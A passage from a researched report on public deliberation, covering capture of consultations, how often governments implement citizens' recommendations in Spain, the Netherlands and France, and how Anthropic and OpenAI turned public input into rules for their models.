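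The organisers promised to publish all the votes and all the ideas typed in at the tables. This is the main safeguard against a slanted summary, because anyone can then write a rival one. It matters even more when software does the summarising. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, nearly 8,000 residents discussed the future of their area online in early 2025, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted their ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Lukensmeyer praises the tools for picking up that people did not want the city to become another Nashville. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from one good example what the tools missed, and the instructions someone gives such a tool can affect its output.

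### Did the funder get what it wanted?

Baker's prediction mostly failed. No cut in Social Security benefits won a majority, and the most popular pension reform was a tax increase for high earners. At least 85% wanted to cut defence spending, and 51% chose the largest cut on offer. His prediction was closer on health, where 61% supported a cut of at least 5% in the public health programmes, though only about 35% wanted a cut of 10% or more. Baker (2010) wrote two days after the meeting that events "didn't quite go as planned".

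Esterling took the results as evidence against manipulation because they resembled ordinary opinion polls. Sides replied that the match might be a coincidence. Unrepresentative participants could have arrived with unusual views, and the discussion could have moved them towards the average. In the six largest sites, 80% of participants said they were very interested in politics, twice the share in a random telephone survey, and 38% had an advanced degree, compared with 12% of the population. A third called themselves liberal and about a fifth conservative. If the framing pushed people to the right, their initial lean to the left could therefore have hidden its effect.

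The evaluators' before-and-after surveys are more useful because they show how the same people's views changed. Some of the changes fit the warning from Page and Jacobs. After the event, 28% of liberals were more supportive of slowing the growth of Social Security and Medicare spending and 19% were less supportive, and conservatives shifted by almost the same amount. About half of the participants who started out neutral became more supportive. But 39% of conservatives also became more supportive of defence cuts, which nobody had accused Peterson of wanting, and only 9% became less supportive. A new federal sales tax would have reduced the deficit, yet 39% of liberals became less supportive of it and only 18% became more supportive.

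Esterling and colleagues suggest that the shared goal of cutting the deficit led both sides to give ground. This is the effect the critics feared, described more favourably. Its size can't be measured from the data because every table had the same goal. The organisers could have given half the tables a different goal, such as reducing unemployment, and compared the answers on pensions. This would have been easy to add, since they had already agreed to seat people at random at the evaluators' request. The evaluators were not completely independent, because they had a small part in the design and MacArthur paid for both the event and their work.

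Peterson's foundation was more successful in setting the topic. The press release opened with participants' "willingness to make tough choices to address growing deficits", but the organisers had told them to make those choices. When asked about the economy, 61% wanted the government to do more to strengthen it, and 51% supported a spending bill even if it increased the deficit. The same participants might have sent Congress a very different message if the meeting had been called "Our Jobs, Our Economy".

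### CIVISTI and CIMULACT

Organisers can also steer a result without meaning to. The Danish Board of Technology led two European projects, CIVISTI and CIMULACT, that asked citizens what future they wanted and used the answers to suggest topics for EU research. In CIVISTI (2008–2011), citizens' panels in seven countries wrote 69 visions. Experts and stakeholders turned these into 30 recommendations, and the panels then met again to check and rank them. CIMULACT (2015–2018) used a similar method with more than 1,000 citizens in 30 countries. It added a step in which organisers and experts worked out the needs behind the visions, and citizens and experts then turned those needs into research proposals at a workshop.

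A panel's vision can change after the panel writes it. Suppose a panel writes: "In 2050 old people live at home, and their neighbours have time to help them because everyone works a shorter week."

1. The organisers group it with other visions about old age and record the need as "ageing well at home".
2. Experts propose research that would meet this need, such as safer housing, remote medical care and sensors that detect a fall.
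3. The experts combine the proposals into a recommendation to fund "technologies for independent living".
4. The panel meets again and confirms that the recommendation reflects its vision, because it does concern old people living at home.
5. The European Commission receives a request for sensors with the citizens' approval attached.

The shorter working week and the neighbours have both disappeared. No one acted in bad faith. The organisers had to group the visions somehow, the experts proposed what they knew how to study, and a research programme can fund a sensor but not shorten the working week. The Commission funded both projects and was the intended user of the results, which fixed the form of the answer before citizens began writing.

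The panel's check in step 4 catches a recommendation that contradicts the vision, but it is bad at catching one that leaves out half of it. It would work better if the organisers showed the panel its original sentence beside the recommendation and asked what was missing. They could also let citizens say that a vision needs a new law or more free time rather than research. AI companies face the same problem when they translate public views into model rules, especially if their own staff decide which proposals to adopt, as at OpenAI.

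### Does consultation only lend legitimacy?

A more radical criticism is that the powerful hold consultations mainly to make their decisions look democratic. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, made the classic case in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She ranked forms of participation by how much power they gave citizens, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. She counted consultation as tokenism when nothing ensured that officials would take citizens' views into account. By this argument, even balanced evidence does not help if the sponsor has already decided.

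Mona Sloane and colleagues brought the criticism to AI in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), which warned of "participation-washing". A company can call a system participatory because many people labelled its data or tested it, even though they had no say in its purpose. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, agree that people who supply data, for example by writing online reviews, typically have no meaningful influence over the design. They list the decisions in which the public could have a say. The first is whether to build the system at all, and later ones include the choice of training data and of the system's objectives. A company that asks the public only how its chatbot should talk about abortion has already made most of these decisions itself.

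The criticism is right about many exercises, but it can be too sweeping. Sponsors who wanted only an endorsement would be unwise to let thousands of people vote and then publish the results. The budget meeting's published results showed that participants wanted higher taxes on millionaires and deep defence cuts. Robert Kuttner, a liberal journalist who had attacked the Peterson Foundation's role, soon cited the meeting's "surprisingly progressive conclusions" against the deficit campaign. The British government paid for *GM Nation?* and got a report full of hostility to GM crops. Levine adds that the realistic alternative to a flawed meeting is the ordinary contest between lobbies, which in his view had produced priorities well to the right of those the participants chose.

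The share of participants who agreed that elected officials in Washington "don't care what people like me think" rose from 53% to 62% during the day of the meeting.

The strength of this defence depends on whether the findings are published. The sponsor's opponents can use an unwelcome finding only if they can read it, and a sponsor who controls the summary can advertise that 3,500 people took part while saying little about what they wanted. Publishing the findings also does not answer the complaint that the main decision was made before the exercise began. To judge that complaint, an outsider needs to know what was still undecided at that point.

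### What an outsider needs to know

Six facts would reveal most kinds of capture:

- who paid, how much each funder gave and on what conditions
- who wrote the question, and what the sponsor had already decided by then
- who chose the experts and approved the briefing material, and what objections they overruled
- who recruited the participants and facilitators, and whether participants could add options or reject the question
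- who wrote the summary, or instructed the software that did, and where to find the original votes and comments
- whether participants approved the final text, and who paid the evaluators

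## Why are so many recommendations not carried out?

A public deliberation can avoid capture at every stage and still change nothing, because the people who receive its recommendations are usually free to ignore them. It is hard to tell how often they do, because the implementation rate depends on what one counts.

### How to count

Suppose a citizens' assembly sends its city council 100 proposals. Three years later the council has enacted 20 as written and 30 in a weaker form, and has done nothing about the rest. The council's records show that it had planned 15 of the 50 enacted measures before the assembly first met.

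A disappointed member of the assembly counts only the proposals that the council enacted as written and gets 20%. The council's press office counts every proposal the council has acted on and gets 50%. A researcher who wants to know what the assembly may have changed leaves out the 15 existing plans and gets 35%. All three figures are accurate, but even 35% probably overstates the assembly's influence, because the council might have thought of some of those 35 measures by itself. If 12 of the 15 existing plans are among the 20 proposals enacted as written, only 8% of the proposals were both new and enacted as written.

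The percentage also depends on which proposals are counted. If the council excludes 25 proposals that it says are outside its powers, it can report acting on 50 of the remaining 75, or 67%. These percentages count every proposal equally, so they don't show whether the council built the tram network that the assembly wanted most or only the bicycle stands.

A few rules would make such figures easier to compare:

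- Keep every proposal in the total, including those the authority says it has no power to carry out.
- Give separate figures for proposals carried out as written, carried out in a weaker form and not carried out.
- Mark the measures that the authority had planned before the exercise began.
- Count actions rather than promises, and give the date of the count.
- Say who made the judgements, and what happened to the participants' top priorities.

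The 80% that officials reported for Alternatives for Washington came with almost none of this information.

### 571 proposals in Spain

Researchers have rarely tracked what happened to large numbers of proposals. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) did so for proposals that residents had made to local councils in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid between 2007 and 2011. The researchers chose 39 participatory processes, mostly at random within groups that ensured a mix of regions, town sizes and formats. They took no more than 20 proposals from any one process, so that one long plan could not dominate the results. A paper on the method by Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith counts 611 proposals from 25 municipalities.

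In 2014 the researchers checked official documents and media reports and held 162 interviews with officials, politicians and participants. They left out 40 proposals because important informants contradicted one another. A council's agreement to act counted as implementation only if the council had then taken some action.

The councils fully carried out about 36% of the proposals, changed or only partly carried out about 32%, and rejected or abandoned the remaining 32%. Changes included building something in a different part of town, or running an activity at weekends when residents had wanted it on weekdays. The implementation rate is 36% or 68%, depending on whether the middle group is counted. Font and colleagues did not set out to measure what the processes had caused, so they give no figure that excludes existing plans. They suspect that many of the successful proposals would have gone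 ahead anyway.

Their statistical model estimates how each feature changed a proposal's chance of full implementation when the other measured features stay the same.

| Feature | Chance with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support from both politicians and officials | 46% | 17% |
| Low cost (compared with high cost) | 49% | 24% |
| Money available from outside the council | 49% | 31% |
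| A challenge to the council's existing practice | 26% | 42% |
| Participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |
| Facilitators, outside consultants and good information (compared with none of these) | 45% | 24% |

Whether a proposal was carried out depended mostly on the proposal itself. Councils tended to choose cheap measures that they already liked, which is why Font and colleagues speak of cherry-picking. Only three of the 39 processes had no fully implemented proposals, and only four had all of theirs carried out. The town's size, wealth and previous experience with public participation made no clear difference.

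The overall rate is probably higher than the rate for participation in general. The researchers could not include badly run processes that had left no records, and they relied partly on council staff, who had a reason to present their work favourably. Many of the proposals were also modest. The researchers asked about internal support years later, when an official may well have remembered supporting a footpath that the council had since built, which would exaggerate the effect of support. This is less of a problem for the finding on cost, because the relative cost of a footpath and a swimming pool does not depend on what officials remember.

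### The Dutch debate on energy policy

In 1974 the Dutch government decided to build three large nuclear power stations, but soon suspended the plan. When people were later invited to comment on possible sites, they insisted on discussing whether the country should build the plants at all, as Bierman-Beukema toe Water, Reijnders and colleagues (1985) recount in *De plaatsing van nieuwe kerncentrales*. The government agreed to hold a broad public debate on energy first, and in 1981 it installed an independent steering group, which included Bierman-Beukema toe Water, to run the debate.

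The group spent over a year collecting and checking claims from all sides. In early 1983 it moved on to thousands of local meetings. These usually consisted of an information evening and, two weeks later, a discussion at which people filled in a questionnaire. About 41,000 people received a form and 25,635 returned one, according to the steering group's own last newsletter (Stuurgroep Maatschappelijke Discussie Energiebeleid, 1984). Of those who returned it, 47% wanted to give up nuclear power and soon close the two existing plants, 30% wanted to keep those plants but build no more for the time being, and 21% wanted to expand nuclear power. The group concluded that the government should not build new plants now but could keep the old ones open.

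The participants' self-selection does not explain the result. Bierman-Beukema toe Water reports that the group also commissioned representative surveys, one of which used the same questionnaire. The general public's views were less extreme than the participants' but not greatly different.

Dutch ministers had shown little interest in waiting for the result of the debate on nuclear power. According to *1981, Brede Maatschappelijke Discussie*, a page on the Dutch nuclear history website Kernenergie in Nederland, Prime Minister Dries van Agt said in January 1981 that he was already convinced nuclear power was needed. He said the country first needed a debate to drum this into the people. The page also reports that in February 1983, while the discussions were under way, the cabinet of a new prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, announced that the existing plants would stay open whatever the outcome.

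On 11 January 1985, a year after the final report, the government proposed at least two new nuclear plants, and parliament accepted the plan in June. According to *Uitbreiding kernenergie Borssele* (1985), a note by Provinciale Zeeuwse Energie Maatschappij, a regional utility that hoped to build some of the plants, the government wanted cheaper electricity, a wider mix of fuels, more jobs and cleaner air. One member of the former steering group called the decision "socially unacceptable" in a newspaper.

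The plants were still being planned when the Chernobyl reactor in Ukraine exploded in April 1986, and the government then put its plans on hold. The public's main recommendation would therefore be counted as rejected in 1985 but as carried out in 1990, even though the government stopped because of the accident and not because of the 25,635 questionnaires.

### The French Citizens' Convention on Climate

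In April 2019, after months of protests by the "yellow vests", President Macron announced a citizens' convention on climate. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, had to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". According to CESE, the official advisory council that organised the convention, they delivered their 149 proposals on 21 June 2020 after more than eight months of work.

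According to *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (Pech and Pisani-Ferry, 2020), Macron had promised to submit the most fully developed proposals "without filter" to a referendum or a vote in parliament, or to put them directly into regulations. This left open who would decide which proposals were developed enough. The convention's members understood the promise more strictly. In a text addressed to their fellow citizens, they wrote that "without filter" meant the government would neither reword nor adapt the proposals. Even if a president sends a text to parliament unchanged, however, he cannot guarantee that parliament will pass it in that form.

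Macron received the members at the Élysée Palace on 29 June and accepted 146 of their 149 proposals. The government confirmed this in *Bilan de la Convention citoyenne pour la transition écologique*, its answer to a written question from the deputy Jean-Marie Sermier. The three he rejected were a speed limit of 110 km/h on motorways, a 4% tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The government soon altered some of the accepted proposals. For instance, the convention wanted to make ecocide, meaning severe damage to the environment, a crime, but the government's bill made it a lesser offence. When the members later graded the government's response, they gave this measure 2.7 out of 10, the French news site Natura Sciences reported. A source at the environment ministry replied that the government had openly disagreed with the convention on ecocide.

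By late 2020 the government listed 51 measures as partly or fully implemented. Réseau Action Climat, a network of climate campaign groups, disputed about 30 of them in *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (CDURABLE.info, 2020). The implementation rate was 34% by the government's count and about 14% by the campaigners'. Both figures are provisional because the main climate bill reached parliament only in 2021.

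Two examples show how such a gap can arise. Réseau Action Climat found that 12 measures the government counted were missing from the 2021 budget bill. Those measures could have taken effect by another route, so their absence from the bill doesn't prove that the government had done nothing. On household waste, parliament had extended a trial from five years to seven. The trial lets local authorities charge people according to how much they throw away, but each authority still had to decide whether to use it. The extension could be classed as implementation, partial implementation or only a longer trial.

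The climate bill's rule on labels that show a product's environmental impact is even harder to classify. In their comparison, the convention's members acknowledge that the bill went further than a law from early 2020 (Convention citoyenne pour le climat, 2021). That law made the labels compulsory only if the EU did too, while the bill required only that a French rule be compatible with EU law. But the government had already been moving towards such labels before the convention reported, and the bill left important details to later decrees. In the worked example of the 100 proposals, this one could count as a weakened measure, an existing plan or both.

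### What stops a recommendation?

French ministers are supposed to answer deputies' questions within two months, but nothing happens if they don't. In May 2021 the deputy Paula Forteza asked the environment minister, on behalf of a citizen, about the promise to pass on the proposals of the Citizens' Convention on Climate (CCC) unfiltered. She renewed the question in January 2022, and it lapsed unanswered in June 2022, when her term ended (Forteza, 2021, *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*).

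*Reflections from the Chair* (Ni Shuilleabhain, 2026), by the chair of Ireland's citizens' assembly on biodiversity, explains that the assembly's terms of reference required its recommendations to go to a cross-party committee of parliament. The committee backed all of them, and in 2024 the government published an official response that supported all but ten. This looks much better than the French result, but it is stated support, which Font and colleagues refused to count. The Irish government had also declared a biodiversity emergency before it called the assembly, so it was probably receptive to the recommendations.

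Participatory budgeting offers firmer evidence that committing in advance helps. Residents decide how to spend money that the council has usually already set aside, and often some of them monitor what happens next. In Spain, proposals from participatory budgeting had a 51% chance of being fully implemented, compared with 30% for those from other formats.

One reason is a change of leader. Several American goals programmes ended when their governor or mayor left. The Dutch case partly fits this pattern. A comment in the economics weekly ESB (1983) pointed out that the Christian Democrats had governed with Labour in 1977 but now governed with the VVD, a right-wing liberal party. However, Van Agt had made up his mind on nuclear power before the debate really began. In France, the same president made the promise and oversaw its weakening.

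A government can turn against a body that it set up itself, as happened in New Zealand. Robert Muldoon's government created the Commission for the Future in 1976 to study the country's long-term options and encourage the public to discuss them, then abolished it in 1982. One of the commission's last publications dealt with how New Zealand would fare after a nuclear war. This was an awkward subject for an ally of the United States, but that does not prove that the report caused the abolition. The Planning Council, a related body that worked on more immediate economic and social questions, survived until 1991. The commission had no power over any decision, so ministers could easily do without it, and after it was abolished nobody had the job of finding out what had become of its ideas.

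The Spanish results support both cost and conflict with existing policy as explanations, but the two are hard to separate because a costly proposal usually takes money from something the council already does. The French case helps to separate them because the three proposals that Macron rejected outright would not have cost the state much, and the dividend tax would have raised money. But that tax clashed with his policy of lower taxes on investment, and an earlier cut in the speed limit on ordinary roads had helped to provoke the yellow vest protests. He seems to have rejected the three proposals for political reasons rather than because of their cost.

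The Dutch government likewise rejected the public's advice, even though following it would have avoided spending more than 5 billion guilders on each power station it wanted to build. The government expected the stations to make electricity cheaper and thought the country could not afford to follow the advice.

**Vague or incompatible recommendations.** The Scottish assembly's broad recommendations were hard to turn into policy. In the Dutch debate, the questionnaire let people oppose every source of energy at once. Bierman-Beukema toe Water points out that at most 18% of participants supported burning much more coal, and nearly half wanted to burn as little as possible. Participants were also reluctant to use oil. The government then planned to convert power stations to coal, and hardly anyone complained that it was ignoring the public. She found the outrage over nuclear power "somewhat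 selective". A better questionnaire would have asked people to choose enough sources to meet a given demand, so that anyone who rejected coal had to choose another source or accept using less energy.

Precise proposals are not always carried out either. The French convention's proposal on ecocide was specific, but the government still weakened it. The precision made the change easy to notice. The Spanish study did not measure vagueness, so there is less evidence for vagueness as a cause than for cost.

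Governments may ignore recommendations because few people have heard of the exercise, or because those who have heard of it care more about other things. *Technology, risk and democracy* (Hagendijk and Terpstra, 2004) reports surveys from 1982 and 1983 in which awareness of the Dutch energy debate rose from 47% to 61%, while the share of people who thought energy was the most urgent issue fell from 50% to 29%. Nuclear weapons, unemployment and falling incomes worried people more. In October 1983 about 550,000 people marched in The Hague against nuclear missiles, but the decision to build new reactors caused little public outrage in 1985. Although more people knew about the debate by its end, ministers had less to fear from ignoring it.

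Falling opposition to nuclear power may also explain the quiet. Mulder (2012), in *The dynamics of public opinion on nuclear power*, compared opinion polls and found that opposition to new plants fell steadily after 1981. By early 1986, just before Chernobyl, opponents were no longer an absolute majority. Mulder suggests that the debate itself may have caused this, because the steering group's effort to consult people restored some of their trust in government. If so, the debate helped the government disregard the debate's result. This is hard to prove. American opposition rose in those years, which fits Mulder's explanation, but German opposition also fell, though less than Dutch opposition.

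The French convention is a better test of whether publicity is enough, because it received far more attention than most assemblies. President Macron announced it himself and met its members in public, and campaigners checked the government's claims measure by measure. The Scottish assembly, which most people in Scotland had no contact with, led to little new policy, whereas many of the French convention's ideas reached a government bill. The attention may have helped, but Macron's personal promise could explain the bill just as well, and the ideas were still diluted. Publicity makes it embarrassing for a government to break its word, but does little to change its view of a particular proposal, such as a 4% tax on dividends.

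### Should governments be free to refuse?

The main argument for letting elected governments refuse recommendations is that voters can remove a government but not 150 participants picked by a computer. Ministers also have to fit each proposal into a budget and weigh it against the interests of people who did not take part. In the Dutch case, participants objected to coal, oil and nuclear power, and no government could have satisfied all three objections and still supplied enough electricity unless people used much less energy. The steering group insisted that its debate should not become a "pseudo-referendum", and Bierman-Beukema toe Water did not think the debate would have failed if the government built new reactors.

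She did add that a government that departs from such a clear result needs very strong and convincing arguments, and that without them people's faith in politics will suffer. Lerman (2026), in *Toward a Framework & Evidence for Innovation in Co-Governance*, similarly proposes that the government need not adopt every recommendation but must at least report back and explain why it adopted some and not others. Lerman warns that people who see no result from their work may leave more cynical than they arrived. This is plausible, and in the 1983 Dutch survey 60% of people strongly doubted that their opinions would influence decisions. But they may have felt the same about politics in general, and Lerman acknowledges that there is little rigorous evidence that such exercises consistently increase trust when they go well.

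A duty to give reasons also helps people who never took part, because they can check the reasons for errors. The Dutch government explained that it assumed demand for electricity would grow by at least 1% a year, calculated a shortage of 5,300 megawatts by 2000 and proposed to fill most of the gap with nuclear power. An opponent could dispute each of these steps, which would have been impossible if the government had said only that it had "taken note" of the debate. In 1983 ESB had already argued that lower forecasts of energy use weakened the case for new plants.

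The duty to reply has limits. The Australian government answered every idea from the Australia 2020 Summit in writing but adopted very few. Officials can also write a polite paragraph about each proposal without giving the real reason for refusing it. A reply is more useful if the government gives it by a fixed date, states whether it will adopt, change or reject each proposal, and names who is responsible for the next step. A parliamentary committee could then question ministers about the weak answers, and question them again a year or two later to see which promises they had kept.

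A duty to give a reasoned answer to each proposal would be less demanding for a government than what Macron promised. He needed the agreement of parliament and, in some cases, the EU to pass 146 proposals into law unchanged. His ministers could have given a reasoned answer to each of the 149 without anyone else's agreement.

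## How have AI companies turned public views into rules for their models?

An AI company writes the rules for its own models and can change them whenever it likes, whereas President Macron needed parliament to pass the climate convention's proposals. In 2023 Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had voted on and largely written. In 2025 OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries judge chatbot replies, then revised some of its rules. Both companies published much of their data, so outsiders can follow most of the steps from a participant's opinion to a rule. But the traceable effect on the models people use has been small. Anthropic added one principle, and OpenAI made some of its wording clearer.

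### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic was already training its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. Staff write a list of principles, called a constitution. During training, a model compares two replies to the same request and picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. A very large number of these choices then shape how the final model answers. Whoever writes the principles can therefore influence the model's behaviour without changing the software.

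*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, let members of the public supply the principles for a model. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. The team could not match the sample on race because the company did not track it. The team turned away anyone who had neither read news about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would do little harm, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the same figure suggests that the filter may have excluded a large minority, whose lives chatbots also affect.

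Participants saw the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They received no briefing material and could not reply to one another, so most of the votes were probably first reactions.

The team had learned from its pilots that people who start with an empty page propose things that are out of scope, so it supplied 21 statements of its own as examples. Seven came directly from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. The participants then submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34, which appears to be the number of votes per statement.)

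The team removed about 850 statements, three quarters of the total, because they were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly written to understand. Where possible, it rewrote statements instead of deleting them. For example, it turned "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about what the AI should never do to users.

Most of these decisions look harmless, but the judgement of what was irrelevant is open to question. The team removed a statement asking that the AI report illegal activity, because no constitution could give a chatbot the means to do so. That was a fair technical point in 2023, but the participant had raised a real question about what an AI should do when it learns of a crime. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a related example, in which a user is frightened of someone outside the house and an assistant oversteps if it contacts the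 police on its own initiative.

### How Polis measures agreement across groups

The team chose among the remaining 275 statements using a Polis measure called group-aware consensus, because a simple majority vote would have let a large group ignore a small one.

The software first compares everyone's votes and places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map. It then divides the map into groups, of which there were two in this case. To score a statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together:

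score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose group A has 900 members and group B has 100.

| | Group A (900) | Group B (100) | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 90% agree | 20% agree | 83% agree | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Second statement | 75% agree | 75% agree | 75% agree | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 |

The first statement has more supporters, 830 to 750, but the second scores three times as high because neither group dislikes it. Scoring statements this way keeps the 100 people in group B from being outvoted on everything and favours rules that most people could accept.

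The protection comes close to a veto. Both statements in the example would fall below the team's eventual cut-off score of 0.723. If two groups support a statement equally, it needs about 85% support in each to pass. A statement supported by all 900 members of group A and 72 of the 100 members of group B would fail, even though 97% of all participants support it.

The score also doesn't account for how large each group is or how strongly its members feel. It depends on how many groups the software finds. If a third group also agreed with the second statement at a rate of 75%, the score would fall from 0.56 to 0.42, even though overall support had stayed the same. The groups are clusters of people who vote similarly, so they may not match the minorities that most need protection. For example, blind people who vote like everyone else on most statements would be part of a larger group, and the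 score would give their views on accessibility no extra weight.

Some of the estimates also rest on few votes. The 275 statements received about 140 votes each on average, so a group with a tenth of the participants would have cast about 14 votes on each statement.

The measure also favours statements that are too vague to divide anyone. The final list includes instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable", which would be little help to a model or a person facing a hard decision. Huang and colleagues quote four of their own example statements in their description of the method. The public's constitution includes the two bland ones almost word for word, that the AI should be as helpful as possible and that it should not say racist or sexist things. It omits the two contentious ones, that the AI should put the needs of marginalised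 communities first and that it should protect free speech even when the content is offensive.

Huang and colleagues concluded that participants tended to agree about how chatbots should behave. Their index of polarisation is one minus the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing. The median statement scored 0.25, which could mean 85% in favour and 10% against. The agreement is real, but participants never had to choose between desirable principles. They could vote for a chatbot that is open "without filter" and also for one that never helps anyone to break the law. Both principles made the list, which has no order of priority for cases where they conflict.

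### From 275 statements to a constitution

The team took statements from the top of the ranking until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number it had counted in Anthropic's own constitution, because it worried that a list of a very different length might disrupt the training. This was sensible engineering, but it also meant that a participant's idea could be left out because of how many ideas Anthropic's staff had earlier written down.

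Three people then independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion. For example, they combined a request for thoughtful and truthful answers with one for honest information into a single principle. The team wanted to avoid giving an idea extra weight just because several participants had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. This was reasonable, but how often people raise an idea unprompted is also evidence of how much they care about it. Anthropic had not merged similar principles in its own constitution, which used the word "harmless" six times.

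Finally, the team turned each statement into an instruction that began "Choose the response that…". The resulting list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's list. Both lists appear in full in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*.

The public's list and Anthropic's share roughly half of their concepts, by the team's own count. Some of this overlap arose because a third of the example statements came from Anthropic's constitution. The public's list puts more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity, balance and sticking to facts. It also covers making responses adaptable and accessible to people with disabilities. More than half of its principles describe something the model should do, while Anthropic's list focuses more on what to avoid.

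The public's list also omits several things that Anthropic had included. It doesn't mention avoiding medical, legal or financial advice, which probably matters more to a company's lawyers than to its users. It also doesn't mention avoiding offence to people outside the West, as one might expect from an all-American sample. About a quarter of Anthropic's principles deal with dangers to humanity or with an AI that wants power, self-preservation or an identity of its own. Only a handful of the public's do, including one about choosing the response with "the least jealousy towards humans". Participants voted without any briefing, so the results don't show whether they didn't care about these risks or just didn't think of them in the few minutes it takes to vote on 38 statements.

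### Did the public's constitution change the model?

Anthropic compared two models, one trained on each constitution, and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from paid raters who chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply. The scores are relative to Claude Instant 1.2, a model Anthropic already offered.

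| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The public's principles did not make the model noticeably less capable or helpful. Huang and colleagues also describe the two models as equivalent on harmlessness, though the 22-point difference was just large enough to be statistically significant. On the usual scale for such ratings, the model with Anthropic's constitution would win about 53 of every 100 comparisons, a difference few users would notice.

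The most striking result was on bias, which was tested in nine categories: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. In the test, a model answers questions about short texts that leave out the information needed to answer. A text might mention an old man and a young man, and the question might be which of them struggled with a phone. A biased model guesses the old man instead of replying that it cannot tell. A model trained on many principles about objectivity should be better at declining to guess, so the public's emphasis on balance is a likely cause of the result. Bias against disabled people fell by a comparatively large amount, which fits the principle on accessibility. But the team did not train models with single principles removed, so it couldn't show which ones made the difference.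 It also trained only one model per constitution, so it's hard to say how much the results would vary between training runs.

On a test of political opinions, both models' answers were closest to those of American liberals. A representative sample of Americans had written the public's constitution, yet the model that used it was two to three percentage points less representative of every political group than the other model, from very liberal to very conservative. The team attributes this to the model declining more often to give a political opinion. This makes sense, because people with strong opinions may still want a chatbot to keep out of politics. A company that trained its model to copy the public's opinions would therefore be doing something these participants had not asked for.

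The same model was more forthcoming on questions with a factual answer. When the team asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained at length how the evidence shows it was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. The team chose its questions to bring out such differences, so the answers do not show how common the differences were.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly measure how closely a model follows its constitution, which is the main gap in their evidence. The raters were also different people from those who had supplied the principles. Anthropic therefore showed that public input can produce a working model that behaves somewhat differently, but not that the participants would have recognised the principles they voted for in its behaviour.

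The experimental model remained a research project. The clearest case of a company adopting public input came in March 2024, when Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution because of the experiment.

### OpenAI's grants for democratic inputs

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each to test ways of giving the public a say in how AI systems behave. It received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. The winning teams tried video discussions, new voting methods and AI tools that turned participants' comments into draft guidelines. In one project, the Meaning Alignment Institute asked 500 Americans which values should guide a chatbot's reply on subjects such as abortion, and which of those values were wiser.

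OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. In January 2024 it reported that the teams had struggled to reach people with poor internet access and had found that people's views often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. The company then set up a small team to work on what it called collective alignment. The grants produced methods and research experience more than rules, and no particular line in OpenAI's Model Spec is known to come from them.

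The first claim that public input had directly influenced a model's rules came a year later, when OpenAI announced a major revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The company credited pilot studies with about 1,000 people for some of the changes but did not say which ones.

### The collective alignment study of 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and were originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

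Polis participants had voted on general principles, but OpenAI thought it would learn more from particular cases. It gave each participant in its study five to 20 made-up requests to a chatbot, with four possible replies to each. Participants ranked the replies and explained their rankings. *CoVal*, a follow-up from the same company (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants also rated possible features of a good reply from −10 to +10 and could add features of their own.

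This method avoids some of the vagueness of the Polis list. A person who ranks four replies to a manager who wants to avoid hiring women has to decide what fairness requires, not just agree that a chatbot should be fair. The drawback is that OpenAI chose the cases. According to Hitzig and colleagues, the requests covered 12 parts of the Model Spec that the company considered open to differing values, such as objectivity, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. They did not cover the chain of command, under which OpenAI's instructions outrank those of developers and users, so participants had no say in whose instructions a chatbot should follow.

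OpenAI then looked for where the participants disagreed with its rules, the Model Spec. The participants had not read the Spec, so the company gave it to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had the model rank the same replies as the rules seemed to require. On average, participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

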